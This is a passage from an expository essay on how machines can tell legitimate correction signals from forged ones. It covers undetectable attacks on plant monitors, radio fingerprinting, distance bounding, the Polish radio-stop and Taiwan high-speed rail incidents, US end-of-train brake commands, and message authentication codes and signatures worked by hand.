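Faults and attacks both enter through u. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks. When a monitor correctly reports that u is not zero, the cause may therefore be sabotage or a broken pump.

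Write y(x₁, u, t) for the readings at time t when the plant starts in state x₁ and receives the input u. An attack is *undetectable* if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ for which

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

During an undetectable attack, the sensor readings are exactly what the undisturbed plant could have produced from some starting state. Because the equations are linear, subtracting the undisturbed history from the attacked one gives a third possible history, in which the attack moves the plant while every sensor reads zero. Engineers call these hidden motions the *zero dynamics*. An attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only these motions.

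Two tanks make this concrete. Each holds 50 units of liquid, and the only sensor reports the sum of the levels, 100. An intruder pumps liquid from the first tank to the second at rate u, so that

ḣ₁ = −u, ḣ₂ = u, y = h₁ + h₂, and therefore ẏ = 0.

After 30 units have moved, the tanks hold 20 and 80, and the sensor still reads 100 even though the second tank may be about to overflow.

Knowing that both tanks started at 50 would not help detect the transfer between them. Chen, Kar and Moura (2015) proved in *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* that full knowledge of the starting state exposes every attack except those that contribute nothing to the readings, and the transfer contributes nothing to them.

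A monitor could also inject a test signal that the intruder doesn't know about. Suppose it adds 5 units to the first tank and checks that the sensor rises to 105. The sensor will do so whether or not anyone has moved liquid between the tanks, because the effects of the two inputs add in a linear system. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved in general that test signals don't change whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an attacker can design one without knowing the test signal. Test signals do help against a cruder attack that replays old sensor readings, since those readings lack the response to the new test. Random noise doesn't remove undetectable attacks either, and it may let an attacker hide further changes that look like noise.

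Changing the plant or its sensors can make the transfer detectable. A separate sensor on each tank would reveal it at once. If the tanks drain at different rates, a monitor could also detect it by following the total over time. For example, if the first tank loses 10% of its contents per hour and the second loses 5%, the total falls at 7.5 units per hour with 50 units in each tank, but at 6 with 20 in the first and 80 in the second. Pasqualetti and colleagues found a similar advantage to tracking changes over time in a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. A monitor that checks each moment separately can miss an attack that falsifies as few as four measurements. A monitor that uses the grid's dynamics detects any falsified measurements, provided it has one generator's angle from a sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with.

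Even a monitor with no blind spots would detect only departures from expected behavior, which somebody has to specify. The equations above leave out known inputs, such as operators' commands, because the monitor can calculate their effects and subtract them. If an intruder types 60 at the engineer's workstation, the software logs a command and the plant responds as expected, so the monitor raises no alarm. But if the engineer turns a valve by hand in an emergency without logging it, the monitor raises an alarm about a legitimate act.

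### Which device transmitted

Some physical evidence of a signal's origin is harder to fake than sending it during office hours. Each radio has slightly different flaws in its oscillators and filters, which distort what it transmits. Engineers call the resulting pattern a *radio fingerprint*.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IriSig-Spoof*, tested fingerprinting on the Iridium communications satellites. From a rooftop in Xi'an, China, they recorded 5.17 million messages from all 66 operational satellites over 32 days. They trained neural networks on the first week and then used them, without retraining, to identify the satellites on each later day. The best version was right 97.75% of the time.

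In a harder test, the researchers used a radio on the ground to imitate the satellites' messages and gave the imitations to a network trained only on real satellite signals. At one setting, the network accepted 94.5% of the real signals and about 14% of the imitations. This 80-point gap implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.8 between the two sets, so the fingerprint carried a lot of information. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of real signals to be flagged, the network caught 52% to 59% of the imitations, depending on where the ground radio stood. All the imitations came from one radio, so the results may not hold for others. *Watch This Space* (2023), an earlier study of the same satellites, reported a 12% error rate against replayed messages at the setting where the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal.

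Other systems have done far worse. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a laboratory test with four legitimate transmitters, in which a network reached 99.95% accuracy in training but accepted about 96% of an outsider's impersonations. The researchers concluded that the network had mixed up traits of the hardware with traits of the surroundings. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in detectors trained on imitations from only one or two indoor positions. The detectors were almost perfect in those positions, but in some new ones they rated imitations as more genuine than real signals, even with the same equipment. Training on a third position largely fixed the problem in the places they tested.

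Even when a detector is highly accurate, it can thus be unclear what it has identified. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, examined recordings of 122 radios of the same model. Telling them all apart takes 6.93 bits of information, and Han estimated that the signals supplied at least 3.34. But each radio's recordings came from a single session, so some of that information may be about the session rather than the radio. In a separate set of 134 Wi-Fi devices, the signals also reflected the generation of the chip inside. A detector might therefore recognize a make of radio rather than an individual one, and an intruder could buy the same make. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication*, say the field still lacks a basic theory of why a fingerprint should be a reliable identity. They propose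 judging fingerprints by whether they are unique, stable, distinguishable and unforgeable.

Wired industrial equipment can also be identified by its timing. In *Who's in Control of Your Control System?* (2016), Formby, Srinivasan and colleagues used five months of data from a working power substation to measure how long devices took to answer requests. From these times, they could identify the type of device with up to 99% accuracy. In the laboratory, they also timed two relays with similar ratings from different manufacturers. The relays close at slightly different speeds because their magnets and moving parts differ, and a classifier told them apart about 92% of the time. The classifier detected simple forgeries well, though the researchers concede that a more skilled attacker might match the timing. They recommend using the method alongside other defences because it is not accurate enough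 to work alone.

### How near the sender is, and when it replied

The strongest physical check uses the speed of light. In *distance bounding*, the receiver sends an unpredictable challenge and measures the time t until a correct reply arrives. The challenge and the reply each have to cover the distance d, and neither can travel faster than light, whose speed is c, so

d ≤ ct / 2.

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a reply that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the receiver sends a challenge must have come from within 15 metres. A device can seem farther away than it is by answering slowly, but it can't seem closer, because it can't answer a challenge that hasn't reached it. The bound becomes less safe if the receiver subtracts time for the device to process the challenge, since a device that works 10 nanoseconds faster than the receiver assumes will seem 1.5 metres closer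 than it is.

*Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (2023) gives the example of a phone used as a car key. The car must be sure that the phone is no farther away than the measured distance, even if someone interferes with the signals. Otherwise, a thief might relay messages between the car and a phone inside the owner's house. Real receivers must pick out short pulses from noise, so their measurements are less certain than the formula suggests. In *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding*, Rezaee, Singelee and Preneel (2020) found that stricter checks in the receiver could make a relay attack 40 times less likely to succeed without reducing the system's reliability.

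A challenge also helps show when a sender acted. The arrival time of an ordinary signal shows only that someone sent it earlier, and it could be a recording from last month. If the reply has to depend on both the order and a fresh random number, nobody could have prepared it before the number existed, so the sender must have produced it between the challenge going out and the reply coming back. The challenge alone doesn't show which sender replied, so engineers usually use secret keys for that.

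### From physical facts to entitlement

Schnell points out that accusing a student of cheating with AI involves several inferences. The text resembles machine output, so perhaps a machine produced it, so perhaps this student used one, so perhaps the student broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. The plant case requires similar inferences. A waveform may show that the engineer's radio sent the 60, but someone still has to establish that she was using it and that she was entitled to give the order.

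The engineer in the earlier example loses her authority at noon. At one minute past, she sends a 60 from her usual radio, 3 metres from the controller. The fingerprint matches, the distance is right, and a challenge proves that the order is fresh, so the controller obeys her. An hour later her successor, whom the directors have appointed by telephone, sends his first order from a new radio at head office, 300 kilometres away. His order fails the fingerprint and distance checks, although he is the only person entitled to give it.

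To correct these mistakes, the controller would need to know about the directors' two decisions. A better radio receiver would not help, because neither mistake is a measurement error.

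## Signals designated in advance as corrections

Designers can decide in advance which inputs will count as corrections and build the machine to obey them, without working out who sent a signal. In Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", they specify X, the input to detect, and Y, the correction to carry out, but leave out C. Because the machine checks only for X, it obeys an engineer's signal whether or not she still holds her job.

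### Form and place

Designers can designate a signal as a correction in advance by its form or by where it arrives. In the first case, they reserve a pattern, and the receiver acts on any signal that matches it, whatever the source. Many Polish trains, for example, brake automatically when their radios receive a fixed sequence of tones. In the second case, designers reserve an input path, and the machine treats anything that arrives there as a command. The plant's set-point wire works this way, as does an emergency-stop button, which stops the machine whether a hand or a falling box presses it.

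The two methods are prone to different mistakes. Noise and faults rarely produce a long pattern by chance. A random string of 32 bits matches a given 32-bit pattern about once in 4.3 billion tries. But anyone who has recorded a fixed pattern can resend it from anywhere the receiver can pick it up. A wire is easier to protect, because a company can lock the room it runs through, but a short circuit may produce a voltage that the controller reads as 60. Many machines therefore combine the methods and accept only properly formed numbers from a particular input.

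A radio link doesn't restrict who can send commands as well as a protected place does. The researcher Patrick Forck was driving down a highway when his remote control for trailer brakes connected to a stranger's trailer without his approval, according to Cybernews' *Bluetooth brakes leave vehicles vulnerable to remote access and control*. This required no attack, because the brake controllers, made by the Australian firm Elecbrakes, accepted commands from any device in range. CISA issued a warning about three of the firm's products on 19 November 2026. Elecbrakes has released fixes for two of them, which owners must install themselves.

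### The same wish at two places in a loop

A small feedback loop shows how much depends on where an input arrives. Let the plant's output be

y = u + d,

where u is the controller's contribution and d is any outside push on the output. At each step, the controller compares the output with the set point r and changes its contribution by half the difference:

u := u + 0.5(r − y).

At the start r and y are both 100, so u is 100 and d is 0.

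A worker who wants 60 units uses the valve to force the output down by 40, so d becomes −40. The output drops to 60, but the controller measures a shortfall of 40 and raises u to 120, which brings the output back up to 80. If the worker had changed the set point to 60 instead, the controller would have measured an excess of 40 and lowered u to 80.

| Step | Output after a push of −40 at the valve | Output after entering r = 60 |
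|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 95 | 65 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Eventually | 100 | 60 |

The controller does the same arithmetic in both columns. If the error at one step is e = r − y, the error at the next is

r − (u + 0.5e + d) = e − 0.5e = 0.5e.

The error halves each time until y equals r. In the long run, a change in r therefore changes the output by the same amount, while a constant push d has no effect.

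The worker wanted the same thing both times, but the controller has no representation of what anyone wants. Its wiring determines which input counts as a correction, so it would counteract a turn of the valve even if the engineer made it herself.

To hold the output at 60 by working the valve, the worker has to push harder at every step, because the controller adds another 20 each time. After three steps, u has reached 160 and he is pushing with −100. If he then lets go, the output jumps to 160, unless some limit in the plant prevents it.

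The designers could make the valve a place for corrections by wiring a sensor on its hand wheel to the controller, so that the worker's push is measured and added to the set point. If the worker then pushes exactly as before, d becomes −40, r becomes 60, the error is zero and the output stays at 60. But a hand wheel that slipped by itself would have the same effect, because the sensor registers the wheel's movement and not the reason for it.

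### Polish trains stopped by radio

Poland decided to introduce its radio-stop system after a collision near Otłoczyn in August 1980, when a goods train set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train. The signallers knew the trains were about to collide but could not stop either one, and 67 people died, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the independent rail magazine Z Biegiem Szyn.

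Late on 25 August 2023, somebody repeatedly broadcast the stop signal near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, while the Russian national anthem played over the railway's radios. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, the transport news site CFTS reported. Unauthorized signals stopped more trains near Białystok, in the east, on 27 August. On 29 August, such signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

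The trains' equipment checked for the right tones and applied the brakes, as its designers intended. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) reported that the system used no encryption or authentication for these commands, so it did not check who sent them. People could not tell from the signal who was behind it either. Z Biegiem Szyn quotes one government security official who had no doubt that it was Russia and another who said he had no information that Russia was directly responsible.

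Police arrested two men, one a serving police officer, over the stops near Białystok. An appeal court later sentenced one to a year in prison and fined the other 16,000 zlotys for raising a false alarm about a danger, TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary* reported. Defence lawyers had argued that no emergency service acted on the alarm. The judge replied that the trains had stopped automatically and could leave only after railway staff had checked the situation.

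Such misuse was already common. The railway regulator recorded between 482 and 709 unauthorized signals a year from 2018 to 2022. In its report for 2018, it attributed some to thieves who stopped goods trains to steal gravel and fuel. Misuse continued after the arrests. A notice from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, describes the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year, starting in March 2024.

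Poland has been replacing the equipment more slowly than it planned. In August 2023 the head of the track operator, PKP PLK, promised to speed up a switch from analogue to digital radio sets, at a total cost of about 200 million zlotys (Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*). Paganini (2023), in *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, gave 2025 as the target for upgrading the railway's systems.

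GSM-R, a digital railway radio network and a separate project, began full operation on its first sections in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced an extension to about 1,500 kilometres of line from March 2026. The operator expects the network to greatly reduce the risk of unauthorized stop signals. The March extension covers about a tenth of the 15,200 kilometres in the full plan, a figure given in CUPT's *Huge support from the European Funds for improvement of railway safety* (2026). netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* reported that the operator had also finished testing GSM-R on the Central Main Line by autumn 2026.

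### Brake commands to the end of a train

North American freight trains use a designated correction signal with an extra check. A notice in the Federal Register (1997) describes an end-of-train device as a unit in the locomotive's cab linked by radio to a unit on the brake pipe at the rear of the train. The simplest versions only report brake pipe pressure to the cab. In others, the cab unit can also command the rear unit to brake.

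Each message carries a checksum, which is a few extra digits that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits, so that the sender transmits 60 as 606. If noise turns the message into 806, the receiver adds 8 and 0, gets 8 instead of 6, and rejects it. But an intruder who wants to send 80 can do the same sum and transmit 808. The trains use a much better formula, called a BCH code, but it too only helps the receiver reject messages damaged by noise, not forgeries by someone who knows the formula.

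CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory first published that July, classes the protocol's authentication as weak. It lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727, its number in the public catalogue of software and hardware vulnerabilities. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. When CISA last revised the advisory, in September 2025, it did not know of anyone having exploited the flaw. A CISA official argued that widespread attacks would be hard because an attacker would need specialized equipment, deep knowledge of the protocol and access to rail lines (CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US*).

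The security researcher Neil Smith had reported the problem in 2012. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, at first dismissed his report, but in May 2025 it announced that it would start replacing the equipment in 2026. OODA Loop's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* lists roughly 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains. Smith expected a fix to arrive in 2027, according to IT Brew's *OT moves slow to handle threats and transportation is no exception* (2025), and CyberInsider reports that he estimated the whole replacement would take five to seven years. The US government's entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-1727 Detail* (2025), was last changed in June 2026 and still described the protocol as relying on the checksum.

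### Stops that anyone may send

Designers often leave stop signals open to everyone on purpose. Anyone on a factory floor can press the emergency-stop button, because the first person to see a worker's sleeve caught in the rollers may be a visitor or a cleaner. If the button required a staff badge, the machine would keep turning while someone looked for one. Readers of Schneier's post likewise compared the Polish signal to waving a red flag at a train and to school fire alarms, which any pupil can set off.

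Trained staff also need a stop signal that works quickly, and a login screen would delay it. After an accident at a level crossing in July 2024, Poland's rail accident investigators recommended a new duty for the signaller responsible for the crossing, who would have to send the radio-stop alarm if the crossing's automatic equipment developed a fault while a train was approaching (State Commission on Railway Accident Investigation's *Annual Report 2024*).

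An open stop also changes what legitimacy depends on. If the company's rule lets anyone who sees a danger stop the machine, the order is legitimate if there is a danger, whoever sends it. The two men near Białystok broke a rule of this kind, since the court punished them for making up a danger. An identity check would not catch every such case. Poland's accident statistics include unjustified stop signals from railway staff, who could presumably pass one.

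Letting anyone send a stop signal is reasonable only if stopping is fairly safe and the signal can do nothing else. A hospital would not let any passer-by stop a patient's ventilator, for example, because stopping it could kill the patient.

### How sure a machine needs to be

Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to obey an order that nobody has verified. Let p be the probability that the order is warranted. Let C_obey-wrongly be the cost of obeying an unwarranted order and C_ignore-wrongly the cost of ignoring a warranted one. Obeying then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_obey-wrongly, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × C_ignore-wrongly. Obeying is cheaper when

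p > C_obey-wrongly / (C_obey-wrongly + C_ignore-wrongly).

Suppose an unnecessary stop at the plant costs 1 unit of money and ignoring a real emergency costs 1,000. The threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the controller should stop even if 99 out of 100 stop signals are false. If the order to go from 100 to 60 is false, obeying it might make the plant miss deliveries for weeks, at a cost of 500. If the order is genuine and the controller ignores it, the company makes some unwanted stock until the engineer notices and telephones, at a cost of 50. The threshold for this order is 500/550, or about 91%.

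When 999 of every 1,000 orders on a line are warranted, the controller should obey both orders to stop and orders to change its target. If an intruder gets in and only 500 are warranted, it should still obey the stop orders but not the target changes. Its designers can work out the thresholds and build in a different response for each input, so the controller needs no concept of an emergency to follow this policy.

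The Polish figures allow a rough test of the policy on real stop signals. State auditors found that radio-stop had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017, while the track operator recorded 1,873 unauthorized signals. Counting only these signals gives

p ≈ 58 / (58 + 1,873) ≈ 3%.

That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out justified signals sent when no accident would have happened anyway. In 2021 people used the system 706 times, and investigators could not identify the sender in 460 cases. If all the identified senders had a good reason and none of the others did, p was about 35%.

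Even at 3%, obeying every signal is the better policy if preventing an accident does more good than about 32 wrongful stops do harm (1,873/58). It probably does, if wrongful stops are as harmless as the operator maintains. Its head said in 2023 that they never affected safety and delayed passenger trains by between tens of seconds and a little over ten minutes (Radio Kraków). But the trains near Szczecin waited longer. The auditors also thought that misuse created a risk of accidents, according to Orszulak's *Raport Najwyższej Izby Kontroli w sprawie bezpieczeństwa na kolei nie jest najlepiej*, and ABW said that the man in Wrocław had risked a large-scale disaster. If each wrongful stop does more harm, the threshold is higher.

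### Which corrections need a check

A legitimacy check is useful only if its result can change what the machine should do. If a check passes 99% of warranted orders and 5% of unwarranted ones, and half the orders on the line are warranted, an order that passes has a 95% chance of being warranted and one that fails has a 1% chance. The change to 60 has a threshold of 91%, so the controller should make the change if the order passes and not if it fails. The threshold for the stop is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% chance that a failed order is warranted, so the controller should stop whether or not the signal passes. A check on stop signals would only add delay and another part that could break.

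This changes once false stops are so common that fewer than about 9% of all stop signals are warranted. With the same check and the same costs, ignoring signals that fail the check then becomes the better policy. At 3%, a signal that failed the check would have only a 0.03% chance of being warranted. Poland may therefore have good reason to protect its stop signal, even if obeying every signal was the right policy while the old radios offered no way to tell warranted stops from false ones. An attacker can also create this situation by sending false stops, since each one lowers the share of signals that are warranted.

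Railways can shorten the delay from a false stop by obeying first and checking afterwards. When misuse became frequent, Polish dispatchers began contacting drivers immediately to ask whether a signal had come from their area. If it had not, the trains could leave within minutes, the operator's head said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*.

An order to restart needs a stricter check than an order to stop. Restarting the plant's machinery while a worker is still caught in it may do 1,000 times as much harm as leaving it off a little longer. The threshold for obeying a restart is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, compared with 91% for the change to 60. The plant can let anyone use its stop button, but it needs some way to establish who is using its restart and set-point inputs.

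## Proving that a signal came from a key holder

The plant's engineer can authenticate an order to restart or to change the output by using a secret in a calculation and sending only the result with the order. This is safer than sending the same password every time, which an intruder could record once and attach to any order. The result of the calculation changes with the order, so an intruder cannot simply copy it from one order to another.

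### What the sender and the receiver compute

The engineer and the controller share a secret key, k. Both use a public formula, f, that turns a key and a message into a short number called a *tag*. To send the message m, the engineer computes t = f(k, m) and transmits t with the unencrypted message.

The controller receives a pair (m′, t′), which an intruder may have altered or invented. It puts m′ and its own copy of the key into the formula and compares the result with t′. It accepts the order if the two numbers match and rejects it otherwise, so acceptance means only that the numbers matched. Bellare and Rogaway call this kind of scheme a *message authentication code*, or MAC.

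A tag looks like the checksum on a train's brake command, but anyone can compute a checksum because its formula has no secret input. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, compared authentication codes with error-correcting codes. Both add extra digits, so that most possible signals are unacceptable. An error-correcting code keeps the likely distortions of a message close to the original, so that the receiver can work out what the sender meant. An authentication code spreads the signals an opponent would want to substitute as evenly as possible over all possible signals, so that he can't find an acceptable one with a small change. Simmons assumed that the opponent knows everything about the system except which key is in use.

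An error-correcting code can also help authenticate a message. Liu and Mahdavifar (2026), in *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking*, encode the message with an ordinary error-correcting code, select bits at secret positions and disguise them by adding more secret bits. If the resulting tag has l bits and each message gets a new key, a forger's first guess succeeds with probability 2^(−l), the lowest possible for a tag of that length. In one version, however, changing only the public order of the codeword's bits altered the chance of a successful substitution more than a thousandfold.

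### A code to work by hand

Suppose the plant accepts output levels from 0 to 100. The key is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), each also from 0 to 100, and the tag for the level m is

t = am + b (mod 101),

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. With the key (17, 5), the order 60 gives 17 × 60 + 5 = 1,025, which is 10 × 101 + 15. The engineer therefore sends 60 with the tag 15. The controller does the same calculation, gets 15 and accepts.

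A second plant uses the key (3, 40). For the order 60 it computes 3 × 60 + 40 = 220, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101, so it rejects the same signal. The voltages on the two wires can be identical. Whether a signal passes the check therefore depends on both the signal and the key stored in the receiver.

Every possible signal passes at some plants and fails at others. For any level, tag and value of a, exactly one value of b satisfies the formula, so each signal passes under 101 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible keys. An intruder who has seen nothing and sends a level with a guessed tag therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of success.

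Now suppose he has intercepted the 60 with its tag of 15 and wants to replace it with an 80. Only 101 keys fit what he has seen, one for each value of a. The tag for 80 must be larger than the tag for 60 by 20a, so it is

15 + 20a (mod 101).

As a runs from 0 to 100, this expression takes every value from 0 to 100 exactly once, because 101 is prime. The correct tag is 52, but to the intruder all 101 tags are equally likely. Seeing the genuine message has not improved his chance of guessing the correct tag, which is still 1/101.

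The code depends on each of its parts. Without b, an order for zero output would always carry the tag 0, and anyone could shut the plant down. Without a, the tag for 80 would always be 20 more than the tag for 60. If the designers divided by 100 instead of 101, 20a could leave only the remainders 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the intruder would succeed one time in five.

A key can safely authenticate only one order. If the engineer also sends the 80 with its tag of 52, an eavesdropper can subtract one equation from the other and get 20a = 37 (mod 101). The only solution is a = 17, which gives b = 5. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security*, prove that if a code gives the best possible protection against a forger who has seen one message, two messages are enough to reveal its key.

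One chance in 101 is too high for a real plant, but the argument works for any prime. With a 39-digit prime, the forger's chance is less than 1 in 10³⁸.

### The price of a low chance of forgery

Simmons found limits that apply to every code of this kind, regardless of the forger's computing power. They are stated in terms of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If there are N equally likely keys, the entropy of the key, H(K), is log₂ N bits. The toy code has 10,201 keys, so H(K) is about 13.32 bits.

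Let W be the whole transmitted signal, the message with its tag. Anyone who sees W learns I(K;W) bits about the key, which is the mutual information between the two, and remains uncertain about the other H(K|W) bits. Let P_I be the chance that a forgery succeeds before the forger has seen anything (impersonation), and P_S the chance that he succeeds by replacing a message he has seen with a different one (substitution). Simmons's bounds are

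P_I ≥ 2^(−I(K;W))
P_S ≥ 2^(−H(K|W)).

The bound on substitution holds because the forger can always guess among the keys that remain possible, and a correct guess lets him forge anything. The bound on impersonation means that a signal can convince the receiver only to the extent that it depends on the key. But this dependence also gives an eavesdropper information about the key. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (Lai, El Gamal and Poor, 2008) points out that lowering one bound therefore raises the other.

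The two amounts of information add up to H(K), so multiplying the bounds gives P_I × P_S ≥ 2^(−H(K)). The larger of the two chances must then be at least

2^(−H(K)/2).

The toy code meets this limit exactly. Seeing one signal cuts the possible keys from 10,201 to 101, which reveals 6.66 bits of the key and leaves 6.66 bits unknown. Both of Simmons's bounds are therefore 1/101, and the combined limit is 1/√10,201, which is also 1/101. In effect, half of the key protects against impersonation and the other half against substitution.

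The limit assumes that the eavesdropper receives a perfect copy of the signal. Lai and colleagues showed that noise can lower the forger's chance of success if it leaves the receiver with an advantage over the eavesdropper. The sender can then transmit while revealing almost nothing about the key to the eavesdropper, so the whole key protects against both attacks at once, and the forger's chance can fall to about 2^(−H(K)). For a key the size of the one in the toy example, that would be 1 in 10,201.

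### Acceptance as a statistical test

Another approach is to treat the receiver's decision as a choice between two hypotheses: the signal came from somebody with the key, or it came from somebody without it. The receiver's evidence is the signal and its own key. *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) uses this approach to derive bounds like Simmons's.

If the engineer sent an order for 60 in the toy code, the key determines the tag, so only 10,201 combinations of key and tag are possible. If a forger sent it, the tag has no connection with the key, and any of 101 × 10,201 combinations can occur. The controller accepts the 10,201 combinations that the engineer could have produced, so a forger has a 1/101 chance of hitting one. *Message Authentication*, a set of lecture slides from 2009, gives the general rule that a receiver who must never reject a genuine message can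 do no better than accept everything the sender might have sent and nothing else.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, measures how strongly the evidence tends to favour a true hypothesis over a false one. If a test never rejects a genuine message and accepts a forged one with probability β, then log₂(1/β) cannot exceed D. When the hypotheses are "key and signal belong together" and "key and signal are unrelated", D is exactly the mutual information I(K;W). So β is at least 2^(−I(K;W)), which is the bound on impersonation.

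The test avoids the earlier difficulty with measuring signals because it uses the key as well as the signal. Suppose the engineer uses a new random key for each order, and an observer without the key watches the line. The engineer's tags are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 100, and so are the tags of a forger who picks at random. The total variation distance between them is 0, so no analysis of the tags could tell the two senders apart. The controller can compare each tag with its key, which raises the distance to 100/101. The general limit on statistical tests still holds, but the secret shared beforehand gives the controller evidence that a better radio receiver could not have found.

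### Keys that last

Supplying a new secret for every order is inconvenient, but a key reused for many orders cannot give the same guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Rosenbaum that a forger who may observe up to r messages under one key has at least a 2^(−H(K)/(r+1)) chance of success, where H(K) is the key's entropy in bits. For a 128-bit key and 1,000 messages, this minimum is about 92%.

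Engineers nevertheless use one key for many messages, because the theorem applies to a forger with unlimited computing power, which no real forger has. A computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key. Unlike the toy code, the MACs in common use therefore rely on the assumption that nobody has a method much faster than trying keys.

Another drawback of a shared key is that the controller holds everything needed to make valid tags. An intruder who reads its memory can forge orders. If the engineer denies sending the 60, the tag does not prove to a court that she did, since someone at the controller's end could have computed it. Simmons left such disputes out of his model by assuming that sender and receiver trust each other completely, an assumption he called unrealistic in general, especially in commerce.

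*Digital signatures* deal with both problems by using two keys. The engineer signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check her signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a well-known method, small numbers are enough to show the calculation. Let the public key be the pair (187, 3) and the private key the number 107. To sign the order 60, the engineer raises 60 to the power 107 and divides by 187, which leaves a remainder of 168. She sends 60 with the signature 168. The controller cubes the signature:

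168³ = 4,741,632 = 25,356 × 187 + 60.

The remainder is 60, which matches the order, so the controller accepts it. If an intruder changes the order to 80, the cube of 168 still leaves a remainder of 60, so the check fails.

With numbers this small, an intruder can factor 187 into 11 × 17 and calculate the private key from that. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long to make factoring impractical. With the bare formula, a forger can also choose a signature first and then calculate which message it signs. The cube of 2 is 8, so 2 is a valid signature on an order to cut output to 8. Practical systems prevent this by signing a scrambled summary of the message instead of the message itself.

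The controller doesn't have to keep the public key secret, but it must prevent anyone from replacing it. If an intruder wrote his own public key over the engineer's, the controller would accept his orders and reject hers. As with the toy code, whether a signal passes depends on what the receiver has stored.

### Old orders sent again

A signal with a valid tag may still be a recording. If the plant keeps the same key, an intruder can record a 60 with its tag and resend both next week, and the tag will match again. Liu and Mahdavifar leave unchanged copies out of their definition of substitution because the receiver always accepts them. The toy code avoids the problem if the plant changes its key after each order, because an old signal then passes only one time in 101.

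When the key stays the same, the engineer can number her orders. The controller stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher. She has to compute the tag from the number and the level together, or an intruder could put a new number on an old order. The stored number also has to survive a power cut, because if it went back to zero, the controller would accept any recorded order again.

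Numbering shows that an order is new to the controller, but not that it is recent. Suppose the engineer sends order number 8, to go down to 60, and an intruder blocks it and releases it six hours later. The controller will obey it if the last order it accepted was number 7. To prevent this, the controller can send a random challenge, as in distance bounding, and accept only an order that arrives within, say, ten seconds and has a tag that also covers the challenge. This requires a two-way link, which a simple radio receiver on a valve may not have.

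### The false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed line

On 5 April 2026 at 23:23, someone outside Taiwan High Speed Rail sent a general alarm over the company's radio system, and trains stopped. Prosecutors indicted a student and an acquaintance that October. The most detailed account of the indictment is *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

The indictment also resolves several disagreements between earlier reports. Some had counted three trains and others four, because three were carrying passengers and a fourth was running empty. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* said the trains stopped automatically but also mentioned an instruction to stop by hand. According to the indictment, the radio system automatically forwarded the alarm to nearby trains, and their drivers then braked by hand. The widely reported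 48 minutes is the sum of the four trains' delays. The company said in a statement reported by the Taipei Times (2026) that normal service resumed at 23:43, after 20 minutes.

The radio system was 19 years old, but its cryptographic keys may have been newer. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reported that nobody had changed the keys in 19 years. In parliament, however, a legislator had said that the system dated from 2007 and had questioned whether the company kept its codes up to date. The head of the Railway Bureau replied that the company dealt with them regularly, according to 聯合新聞網's *高鐵無線電遭盜接…立委曝系統19年未換7道驗證無效 交通部出手了*.

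The legislator also complained that seven verification steps had failed. According to 聯合新聞網's *無線電遭盜接…立委：系統19年未換 7道驗證失效*, these included switching on a handset, unlocking it and sending the alarm. Steps like these can keep a stranger from using one of the company's handsets, but they don't help the receiving system tell that handset from another radio. According to the indictment, the system could not recognize whether a user was authorized. The alarm carried the identity of a company handset, and the system had no effective way to test whether that identity was genuine.

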